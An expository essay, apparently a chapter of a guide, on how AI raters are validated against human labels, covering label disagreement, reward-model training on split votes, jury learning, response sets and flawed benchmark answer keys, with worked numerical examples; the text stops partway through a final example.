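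The research-plan experts' leniency is harder to interpret. Their instructions told them to "be strict" and fail an item if the plan had any relevant weakness, yet they often passed imperfect plans. If the experts were supposed to apply the researchers' standard, the AI raters did so more faithfully. But the experts gave the plans average overall scores of 7.3 and 7.9 out of 10, where 8 meant "only minor mistakes". They may have passed flawed items because they judged the flaws easy to fix.

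Human raters' leniency may also reflect fatigue. Each comparison was supposed to take 45 minutes, and in an earlier pilot the researchers had caught an annotator using a language model. Raters may pass a faulty item because they are too tired to look for the fault or because they don't want to seem harsh. Neither reason has to do with the quality of the answer, so an AI rater shouldn't copy this leniency.

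A developer can test whether human raters are lenient because they are tired or because they are polite. If people pass the same answer more often at the end of a shift than at the start, they are probably tired. If they become stricter when they believe a machine wrote the answer, they may have been polite to the supposed human author, though they may also be prejudiced against machines. Asking raters to quote the passage that satisfies each item would make it harder to pass an answer without effort.

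A yes-or-no question also hides partial fulfillment, because the rater has to record it as a yes or a no. In the website study, just over half of the disagreements concerned medium-priority suggestions, where the annotators struggled to decide how useful a suggestion had to be to count as useful. If people could answer "fully", "partly" or "not at all", the developer could count "partly" as a pass for a student's first draft and as a fail for a hospital trial.

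## Should AI labels reproduce disagreement among people?

When people judge the same answer differently, developers usually keep the majority's label and discard the rest. An AI rater trained to match that label learns nothing about the people who voted the other way. Developers could instead train it to reproduce the split, for example by labeling answer A 60% when 60% of people prefer it to answer B. Whether that is worth doing depends on why people disagreed.

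### What can lie behind a split vote

Suppose a user who has been passed over for promotion three times asks an assistant what to do. The reply lists five steps for making a stronger case next year. Three people call the reply helpful and two don't.

The two raters may have skimmed it. The instructions may not have told them whether to consider the user's earlier messages, where the user had already ruled out most of the steps. They may have taken "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, while the others took it to mean informative. Or all five may have understood the question the same way, but the two think an assistant shouldn't encourage people to chase promotions.

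Rechecking would correct most careless answers, and clearer instructions would settle what raters should read. Asking separately about information and support would show whether raters interpreted "helpful" differently. If they still disagree, they may well differ in their values, and a majority label would hide that difference.

Sometimes the text itself allows two answers. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who asks "Hey. Everything ok?" and hears "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators who must label the reply yes or no could defend either. Plank calls plausible differences like this "human label variation" and separates them from errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right.

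Better instructions help more with some of these problems than with others. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what a speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". More context can resolve ambiguity, but someone has to resolve vagueness by deciding what counts as a stereotype, and people may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the labels.

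In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that as many as a third of expert annotators disagree with each other about an average example in tasks such as spotting toxic comments or misinformation. They cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 once researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

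### What a reward model learns from a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a developer trains a reward model on that share, training looks for the gap g between the two scores that makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.6, a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer instead trains on the majority label, which would be the same for a vote of 95 to 5, the loss is −ln P, which keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as the end of the run.

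Developers can avoid this without collecting many votes on every pair. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, A will win about 60% of the time across similar pairs, and the reward model will learn roughly the right gap. Developers lose this information when they keep only the winner of several votes, or only an AI rater's top choice instead of its probabilities.

Even a reward model with the right gap won't make the trained chatbot give B to 40% of users. If β is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, the best the chatbot can do is to change its odds of giving A rather than B as follows:

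new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

If the model starts from even odds and the gap is 0.41, it gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. The smaller gap still matters when A and B differ in other ways that training rewards, because a one-point bonus for brevity could outweigh a gap of 0.41 but not a gap of 4.

The share also doesn't show whether each person chooses consistently. A 60% share for A could mean that 60 people in every 100 always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, or that all 100 waver and each chooses A 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in both cases, but a chatbot that always gives A would let down the same 40 people every time in the first case and different people at different times in the second. A developer can tell these cases apart by asking the same people again. Those with settled views would repeat their choice every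 time, while the waverers would repeat it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

Plank writes that researchers can resolve variation in labels, by voting or by discarding items on which people disagree, or embrace it, by training on the separate labels. Discarding items wastes data and has sometimes made models worse. But the evidence for embracing variation was limited in 2022. Training directly on separate labels had worked better for images than for text, and nobody had compared the methods comprehensively. Most papers that proposed such methods tested them against a single label per item, so they couldn't show the main benefit.

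### Choosing a jury

If it matters who disagrees, a developer needs to know more than the percentage of people who do. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

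The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the dataset's implicit juries, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

That figure doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and the moderators replaced one set of unelected jurors with another. The predictions for some jurors are also based on few people. Non-binary annotators, for example, must have held no more than about 3% of the seats originally, because a larger share could not have increased 31.5-fold.

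The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. Although it modeled the dissenters, it also predicted the group's combined ratings more accurately, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41.

But some of what the model learned about individuals may just be how strictly they rate. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers raised or lowered a toxicity model's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator, which made its individual predictions far more accurate. A developer may want to adjust for strictness before assigning jury seats, since people who rate more strictly don't necessarily have different values.

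### Ratings with no preference behind them

Reward models and juries both rely on the assumption that a person who chose A preferred A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this is often false. They draw on research into opinion surveys, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

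Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. To illustrate these types, they searched PRISM for cases where one person gave identical replies to the same message scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and judged what caused each difference.

| Type | What produced the rating | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
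| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or didn't read carefully | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater held a real attitude, perhaps not yet a settled one | Train on it and represent the differences | 1 |

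One person rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That looks like a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

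The 44 cases can't show how common each type is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent, and genuine preferences are the type most likely to be consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for finding the types in other data. If a rater's answer changes when an item is repeated later, that suggests a non-attitude. If it changes when the item is reworded, that suggests a constructed preference. If it changes when the order of two answers is swapped, the rater may be settling for the first acceptable answer. Inconsistent answers across several items that involve the same value may mean that the rater has no clear position on it. None of these checks would catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater would consistently answer a different question from everyone else. To detect this, a developer would have to interview raters or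 study how different groups use the word.

The researchers tried the rewording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. It contained three pairs of prompts that were the same request in different words. Ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

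The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened out the inconsistent annotators in advance.

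### Does inconsistency mean there was no preference?

A result this large shows that majority verdicts can depend heavily on which raters stay in the sample. It is weaker evidence that the new verdicts are closer to what people value. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 can't be very inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may keep the harshest raters along with the most thoughtful ones. If raters who stay near 100 outnumber those who stay near 0, this could explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

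People can also give inconsistent scores while having a clear preference. A rater might score two answers 60 and 40 on Monday and 90 and 70 on Friday, preferring the same answer both times. Most RLHF data consist of comparisons, which would show no change. A rater might also reasonably give the same greeting different scores after seeing it beside a curt reply one time and a warmer one another time.

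A person who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating it the same way as a rating that reflects no preference or one that depends on the wording. Ordinary noise cancels out when developers average many ratings, but in PluriHarms the inconsistent annotators leaned toward calling prompts less harmful, and adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't correct that. This counts against treating all inconsistency as noise, which a statistician might suggest doing with a model that has extra settings for each rater and item.

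The objection probably applies least where one answer is plainly better, as the researchers acknowledge. It applies most to sensitive or unfamiliar questions, where developers also have the most reason to preserve disagreement. Before training an AI rater to reproduce a split on such questions, a developer could ask the same people a small share of them again. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the split is weak evidence of differences between them.

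### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

People may also waver because a forced choice doesn't let them say that several options seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model what happens in three stages. The rater has a set of options that seem reasonable, which the researchers call a response set. An error, such as misreading the text, may change that set. The rater then picks one option from whatever remains:

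share choosing an option = sum over all response sets of (share of raters with that set after errors × chance of picking the option from it)

Different response sets can therefore lead to the same votes. If 60% of raters choose "toxic", then 60% may find only "toxic" reasonable while 40% find only "not toxic" reasonable. Or everyone may find both reasonable and pick "toxic" 60% of the time. Collecting more forced choices from new raters wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

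A person and an AI rater can also have identical response sets and still disagree. Suppose a person finds 50 of 100 online comments clearly not toxic and 20 clearly toxic, and could accept either label for the other 30. For those 30, the person picks "not toxic". AI rater X has the same response set for every comment, but picks "toxic" when either label is acceptable. AI rater Y accepts only "not toxic" for the 30 doubtful comments, and also labels five of the 20 clearly toxic ones "not toxic".

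| | Person | AI rater X | AI rater Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labeled toxic | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| Agreement with the person | – | 70% | 95% |
| Flagged, of the 50 that are at least arguably toxic | 20 | 50 | 15 |

A developer using the usual test would choose Y, even though X's interpretation of every comment matches the person's. Adding one instruction ("if in doubt, choose not toxic") would raise X's agreement to 100% but would not improve Y's. If the developer wants to send every arguably toxic comment to a moderator, X needs no changes, while Y misses 35 of the 50. The person's forced choices are also misleading for this purpose, because they label only 20% of the comments toxic when the person would accept that label for 50%.

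Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, the AI rater they selected using forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than the one they selected using response sets. A simple remedy is to let people tick every option they consider reasonable.

Response sets also help distinguish raters' indecision from conflict between them. If most raters tick both "toxic" and "not toxic", a developer can choose either label and satisfy them. If half tick only "toxic" and half tick only "not toxic", half will disagree with any single label. A lazy rater could tick everything, so a developer would still want to include some items with only one defensible answer.

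### Can an AI rater predict how people will split?

An AI rater already assigns a probability to each possible label, which looks like a split among human raters. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better than taking the most likely score. Having the model reason in writing first can shrink the spread of probabilities, much as it pushed Anthropic's AI labels toward 0% and 100%.

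But a more accurate single score doesn't predict how much people will disagree. An AI rater that assigns a 60% probability to one of two doses of a medicine is unsure which is right, but pharmacists might all agree. The spread of scores over repeated runs isn't a reliable measure of human disagreement either, because some of it comes from the model's own inconsistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that AI raters give the same text different scores from one run to the next.

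Checking an AI rater's probabilities against one human label per item can't show whether the probabilities reflect disagreement among people or the rater's own uncertainty. Suppose an AI rater gives answer A a 60% chance on each of 1,000 pairs, one person labels each pair, and A wins 600 times. The probabilities match the results exactly. People might be split 60–40 on every pair, or they might all prefer A on 600 pairs and B on the other 400, with the AI rater unable to tell which pairs those are. A second person's label on each pair would distinguish the two cases, because the two people would agree about 52% of the time if opinion were split on every pair, and every time if everyone preferred the same answer.

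With more labels per item, a developer can score the forecast directly. Plank lists several measures, including cross-entropy, which applies the loss formula above to the AI rater's probabilities. When people split 60–40, a forecast of 60–40 scores 0.67 and a forecast of 90–10 scores 0.98, where lower is better. Ordinary accuracy is the same for both. A forecast of 50–50 scores 0.69, almost as well as the right one, so the test needs items with very different splits. Another measure is whether the AI rater is more uncertain about the items that divide people more.

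Such a test needs a good estimate of the human split. Five votes are too few, because if the population favors A 60–40, almost a third of five-vote samples will have a majority for B. With 100 votes, the observed share will usually fall within ten points of the true one.

The jury model suggests that an AI rater can learn something about who will disagree when it has many labels from each person. The prospects look worse when it has only a handful. *PERSONAJUDGE* tried to imitate individual annotators, but its predictions were barely better than chance when an annotator disagreed with the majority. If those errors tend to favor the majority view, adding up such predictions will make people look more united than they are.

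## Can human-labeled benchmarks recognize a rater better than people?

Developers often choose an AI rater by testing several on answers that people have labeled, then keeping the one that agrees with the labels most often. This test rewards a rater for repeating the labelers' mistakes, as training on human labels does, so a rater that judges better than people can score lower than one that copies them.

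### How the better rater can lose

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of many answers contains a factual error, and one person has labeled each answer yes or no. People are right 80% of the time. An AI rater is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

Another AI rater, an imitator, copies the person's label with probability 0.9 and gives the opposite label otherwise, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time. It is right when it copies a correct label or flips a wrong one, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

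| Rater | Correct | Agrees with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 74% | 90% |
| Perfect rater | 100% | 80% |
| AI rater with independent errors | 95% | 77% |
| Another person | 80% | 68% |

The imitator comes first, although it is the least accurate of the four. A perfect rater scores only 80% because it disagrees with every wrong label, so any rater that scores higher must repeat some of the labelers' mistakes. In general, if people are right on a share h of the items and a rater agrees with them on a share A, the rater can be right on at most 1 − |A − h|. The imitator's score of 90% therefore means its accuracy is at most 90%, but a score of 77% fits any accuracy from 57% to 97% if we don't assume independent errors.

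Developers rarely know how often their labelers are right, but they can estimate it by having a second person label the same items. Two people who make independent mistakes agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². If they agree 68% of the time, and are right more often than wrong, each must be right 80% of the time. The AI rater's accuracy then follows from its agreement rate:

accuracy = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1) = (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.95

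Human labels can reveal a rater that is better than people if the mistakes are independent, because such a rater agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. For the imitator, the same formula gives an impossible accuracy of 117%, a sign to the developer that the imitator's mistakes are not independent of the labelers'.

An AI rater doesn't see the labels during the test, so it can copy only predictable mistakes. Perhaps the person who labeled the benchmark also labeled the training data, and always fails answers with spelling errors. The developer could then relabel the benchmark by a majority vote of five other people. If their mistakes are independent, the new labels would be right 94% of the time, and the better AI rater would score 90% and the imitator 71%.

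### When people make the same mistakes

More labels don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose one item in ten is a trap, such as a false claim in confident wording, and everyone falls for it. People are right 89% of the time on the other items, so their overall accuracy is still 80%.

Two people now agree 82% of the time instead of 68%, because they both give the same wrong answer on every trap. The AI rater, which is right on 95% of all items, traps included, still agrees with people 77% of the time. Its agreement rate was higher than the rate between two people and is now lower, although no rater's accuracy has changed.

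An AI rater that falls for every trap but is right on 95% of the other items has an overall accuracy of 85.5%. It agrees with one person's labels 86.5% of the time, almost ten points more than the better rater does. A majority vote of hundreds of people would be right on nearly every ordinary item but wrong on every trap. Against those majority labels, the rater that falls for the traps scores about 95% and the better rater scores 86%.

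The AI rater may also share some of people's mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time and all its mistakes fall on items that people also get wrong, it agrees with them 85% of the time. If none of its mistakes do, it agrees with them 75% of the time. Two equally accurate AI raters could therefore differ by ten points in how often they agree with people, only because they get different items wrong.

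### How noisy scores limit a correlation

When people give scores instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers usually report how well the AI rater's scores correlate with theirs. Noise in the human scores limits this correlation too. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality, and the highest correlation a perfect rater can reach is

√reliability

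Suppose differences in quality contribute 36 units of variance to one person's scores and noise contributes 64. The reliability of those scores is 0.36, so a perfect rater's scores would correlate with them at only 0.6. A second person's equally noisy scores would correlate with the first person's at 0.36.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, uses an archive of 140 recordings of people speaking English in role-plays about part-time jobs, each scored by about 80 trained raters. For fluency, a single rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of all the raters, but only at about 0.39 with another rater's scores.

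Uehara built an automatic scorer that combines five measurements, such as the share of time the speaker is silent, with a fluency score from a language model that read the transcript. Uehara used earlier research to decide in advance whether each measurement should raise or lower the score, and fitted no part of the scorer to the archive's ratings. On 130 recordings of learners, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the raters' average.

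Averaging more raters increases reliability. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The table shows roughly how the same scorer would have performed when measured against fewer raters, based on Uehara's estimate that r is 0.371.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | about 0.50 |
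| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | about 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A developer who compared this scorer with a single rater would see a correlation of about 0.5 and might reject the scorer, even though it agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the individual raters did.

One person can exceed the 0.62 that Uehara calls the "single-human ceiling". The paper also gives 0.73 for the median rater, which is harder to beat, and about 15 of the 80 raters did better than the scorer. The reliability formula counts any bias that all the raters share as part of the speaker's quality. If all 80 disliked the same accent, reliability would still be near 1, and a scorer that ignored accents would lose marks for it.

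### Do automatic raters match professional translators?

Researchers in machine translation have long compared people with automatic raters, which they call metrics. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation collects human scores for competing translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to re-evaluate leading systems from the 2020 competition, along with human translations.

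The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking each error in a translation with its type and severity. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one point for a minor one, but only a tenth of a point for a minor punctuation error. The penalty for a passage too garbled to analyze was 25 points.

In the original Chinese-to-English evaluation, crowdworkers ranked one of the human translations last out of nine. The professionals ranked it second out of ten, behind only another human translation. The marking scheme doesn't fully explain the difference. When both groups used the same simple scale from 0 to 6, crowdworkers ranked the translation seventh and professionals ranked it second. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten translations all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so they barely distinguished good translations from worse ones.

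Most automatic metrics produced rankings of the translations that were closer to the professionals' rankings than the original human scores were. A developer who tested metrics against the original scores would therefore have penalized some metrics for being closer to the professionals. The professionals' ratings are human labels too, but there is some independent reason to trust them. Without knowing who had written each translation, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, as one would expect if skilled people still translated better than the machines of 2020.

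If metrics can beat crowdworkers, they might also beat professionals. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used one set of MQM annotations as the reference and ranked metrics and other sets of human annotations by how well they matched it. They kept each rater to one set, because overlap would have inflated the agreement between people.

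They measured how accurately each rater ranked whole translation systems, and how accurately it ranked different translations of the same passage. The table gives both accuracies for English-to-German translation. Each row compares a set of professional MQM annotations with a leading metric.

| Test set | Systems: professionals | Systems: metric | Passages: professionals | Passages: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
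| 2020 | 96.5% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| 2022 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| 2023 | 93.5% | 92.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The professionals clearly outperformed the metrics on the 2020 data. By 2023, leading metrics matched them at ranking systems and beat them at ranking translations of the same passage. People who used simpler schemes than MQM often did worse than the metrics. These patterns held when the researchers used other sets of human annotations as the reference.

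Proietti and colleagues still think it is too early to claim that metrics are as good as people. The measure for single passages may favor metrics because they can give any score on a continuous scale, while people's scores fall on a few fixed values. Some of the human annotations may also be poor. In the 2023 English-to-German data, most sets of human annotations ranked systems about as well as BLEU, an old metric that compares surface wording. That test set had only 145 passages, so its results are especially uncertain.

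The translations may also have been too easy to judge. On the 2024 data, a metric that assesses only fluency ranked systems as well as one set of human annotations did, and ranked single passages better. Such a metric should fail badly on fluent translations with the wrong meaning, so its success suggests that the translations differed mostly in small matters of style.

Proietti and colleagues' most serious doubt is that a metric may rank above people only because it has learned the reference raters' habits. They cite a metric that agreed exceptionally closely with those raters because its developers had tuned it to match them. This metric is the imitator from the worked example, and its score would have been indistinguishable from real improvement. They suggest using harder translations, including some from unfamiliar subjects, and paying for better human annotations.

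### Is a low score a sign of better judgment?

A developer who knows that a superior rater can score badly may excuse any bad score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI raters share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most of the other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

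Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three at a time. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's preference with scores from the two researchers who were not in the same discussion.

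Nobody can rule out that the models are right and the researchers wrong, because there is no record of how well the proposals would have worked. But if the researchers' mistakes were independent, a better rater should have agreed with them more than 77% of the time. A score of 60% could therefore reflect superior judgment only if the researchers share mistakes that the model avoids.

The models' behavior makes that hard to believe. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, which shouldn't matter by anyone's standard, models changed the probability they gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models most sensitive to order also tended to agree least with the researchers.

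Another part of the gap may come from a rating convention. Claude wrote each proposal in response to a question about a research problem, and raters were instructed not to focus on how well the proposal answered the question. The models received the same instruction but often didn't follow it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on the question in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

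Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If both this figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 was probably applying a different standard, though the sample is small. It could be sensible to want a proposal to answer the question, but the researchers had asked for something else.

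The human figure of 77% does not show how well experts judge proposals in general, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A more usual calculation, restricted to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so a score in the low forties could come from guessing.

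The researchers' recorded discussions suggest when an AI rater that disagrees with a person might be right. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful AI rater could avoid both mistakes. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and only an experiment could show who was right. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

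A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to reach a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. With more time, the researchers might also have changed some of their labels.

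### When people barely agree with each other

If human labelers rarely agree, even a high benchmark score may mean little. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had AI systems propose astronomy questions using only research published before a cutoff date. Raters then read later papers and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, made partial progress on it, asked it themselves or ignored it. They also judged whether later evidence supported the assumption behind each question.

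To check these labels, Mao had two people and five AI models rate the same 90 items. The two people, one of them a professional annotator, had a kappa of only 0.17. The models' kappas with the professional ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. Every model therefore agreed with the professional at least as well as the other person did, which many developers would count as a pass.

The leading models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60, but they may only have interpreted vague categories in the same way or made the same mistakes. Careful people could disagree about whether a paper "substantially" answers a question or only makes "important" progress on it. A team without human labels might have taken the models' agreement as proof that the ratings were reliable.

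Mao concludes that the categories, not the AI raters, failed the test. With only two annotators, it is hard to tell whether the categories were unclear or one annotator was unusual. Either way, the human labels can't show which model is the best rater, or that a model with low agreement has better judgment. Mao's comparisons between ways of generating questions were more robust, since none reversed under three AI raters.

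### Can an AI rater replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether to use an AI rater instead of hiring more people. The test requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples that they have labeled.

Calderon and colleagues compare how well the AI rater and a randomly chosen annotator match the rest of the group. Their main measure, "average advantage probability", is the chance that the AI's label is as good as or better than the annotator's, judged, for example, by closeness to the majority. They also allow for AI labels being cheaper and faster, so an AI rater can pass even if it matches the group slightly less well than a person does.

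This is fairer than a fixed pass mark such as 80% agreement. In the first worked example, an AI rater that agreed with people 77% of the time would do well, because another person would agree with them only 68% of the time. On a task where people agreed with each other 95% of the time, 77% would be a poor result.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting methods. These were older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck, so a developer should retest the chosen combination on new examples.

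Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can rely on an AI rater's labels once it has passed the test. That is reasonable if the aim is to get the labels the group would have given, but it goes too far if the aim is to get correct ones. The test treats the group as the standard, so an AI rater can pass because it shares the group's bias. In the example with traps, the rater that was right 95% of the time would match the group less well than an ordinary person would, while the rater that fell for every trap would match it better.

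The result also depends on which annotators are chosen. An AI rater might pass when compared with three crowdworkers but fail when compared with three professional translators. Calderon and colleagues describe variations of the test that compare an AI rater with a single expert, give more weight to better annotators, or respect minority opinions. A developer still has to decide who counts as an expert and which annotators are better.

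### Testing for consistency

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI raters without human labels. They gave the raters six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. They counted how often a rater's preference changed with the order. They also counted how many choices would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

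Even the best raters tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both now old) were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs when one model had written all six answers, which made the answers hard to tell apart. People weren't a better standard, since their preferences on complex tasks changed with the order of the answers on about a third of pairs.

Across 13 models, more consistent raters tended to agree more often with human labels on the adversarial part of LLMBar, with a correlation of about 0.8. But consistency is only a minimum requirement. A rater that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and a developer who relied on consistency alone might pick it over a more careful rater whose judgments sometimes varied.

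### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Some benchmarks use questions whose correct answers don't depend on anyone's preference. In JudgeBench, released in 2024, AI raters choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions in areas such as mathematics and programming. ProcessBench is similar but tests raters on the steps of a mathematical solution. A rater can't raise its score on these tests by copying people's taste for confident or long answers, and a rater better than people should score higher than they do.

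Whether a human-labeled benchmark can recognize a rater better than people depends on its answer key, which people usually write too. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests whether AI models can solve research-level problems in theoretical physics, not whether they can judge answers, but it shows how even experts can get an answer key wrong. It asked leading physicists for unpublished problems whose solutions were known, hard to guess and simple to verify. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties on the 50 problems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the benchmark, on what happened next. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, Astra insisted that it was right. The experts rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors of their own. After they corrected the answers, Astra's score rose to 98%.

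A few wrong answers in a key of 50 are enough to hide the difference between a very good model and a nearly perfect one. Other keys are much worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark written by experts. The automatic grader had rejected the model's answers to 98 of them. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model.

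Removing the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The higher score may be somewhat too high, because the audit looked for faults only in questions where the grader had rejected an answer. A faulty question would have stayed in if the model's answer matched the answer key. The same paper reports errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another expert-written physics benchmark.

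These answer keys may have contained more mistakes than many preference datasets, but people could find and correct them. A physicist can redo a calculation and see that the old answer was wrong, but nobody can check which of two research proposals is more promising, at least until someone carries out the research.

Checkable benchmarks also cover only part of what an AI rater has to judge. A rater that can spot an error in a proof may still prefer long-winded explanations to clear ones. JudgeBench wouldn't reveal this preference if the correct answers were as long as the incorrect ones. To find out whether the rater can tell which of two correct explanations a beginner would understand, a developer would need to give both to beginners and test what they learned.

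## How can a departure from human ratings be checked?

When an AI rater contradicts a human label, the developer can ask a qualified person to look at the item again, read the AI rater's reasons and decide whether to change the label. *TheoPhysEval* reports an informal version of this check, in which physicists reviewed their answer key after GPT-6 Astra disputed it.

Having a person review the AI rater's reasons approximates idealized judgment. The reasons may include a fact the first rater missed, and the review gives someone more time to think. It does less to correct biases, because a reviewer who is too easily impressed by confident writing may be impressed by the AI rater's reasons too.

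Reviewing only the answers on which the raters disagree saves a lot of work. Suppose a person and an AI rater each label 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. The person is right 80% of the time, the AI rater is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater right | 760 | 190 |
| AI rater wrong | 40 | 10 |

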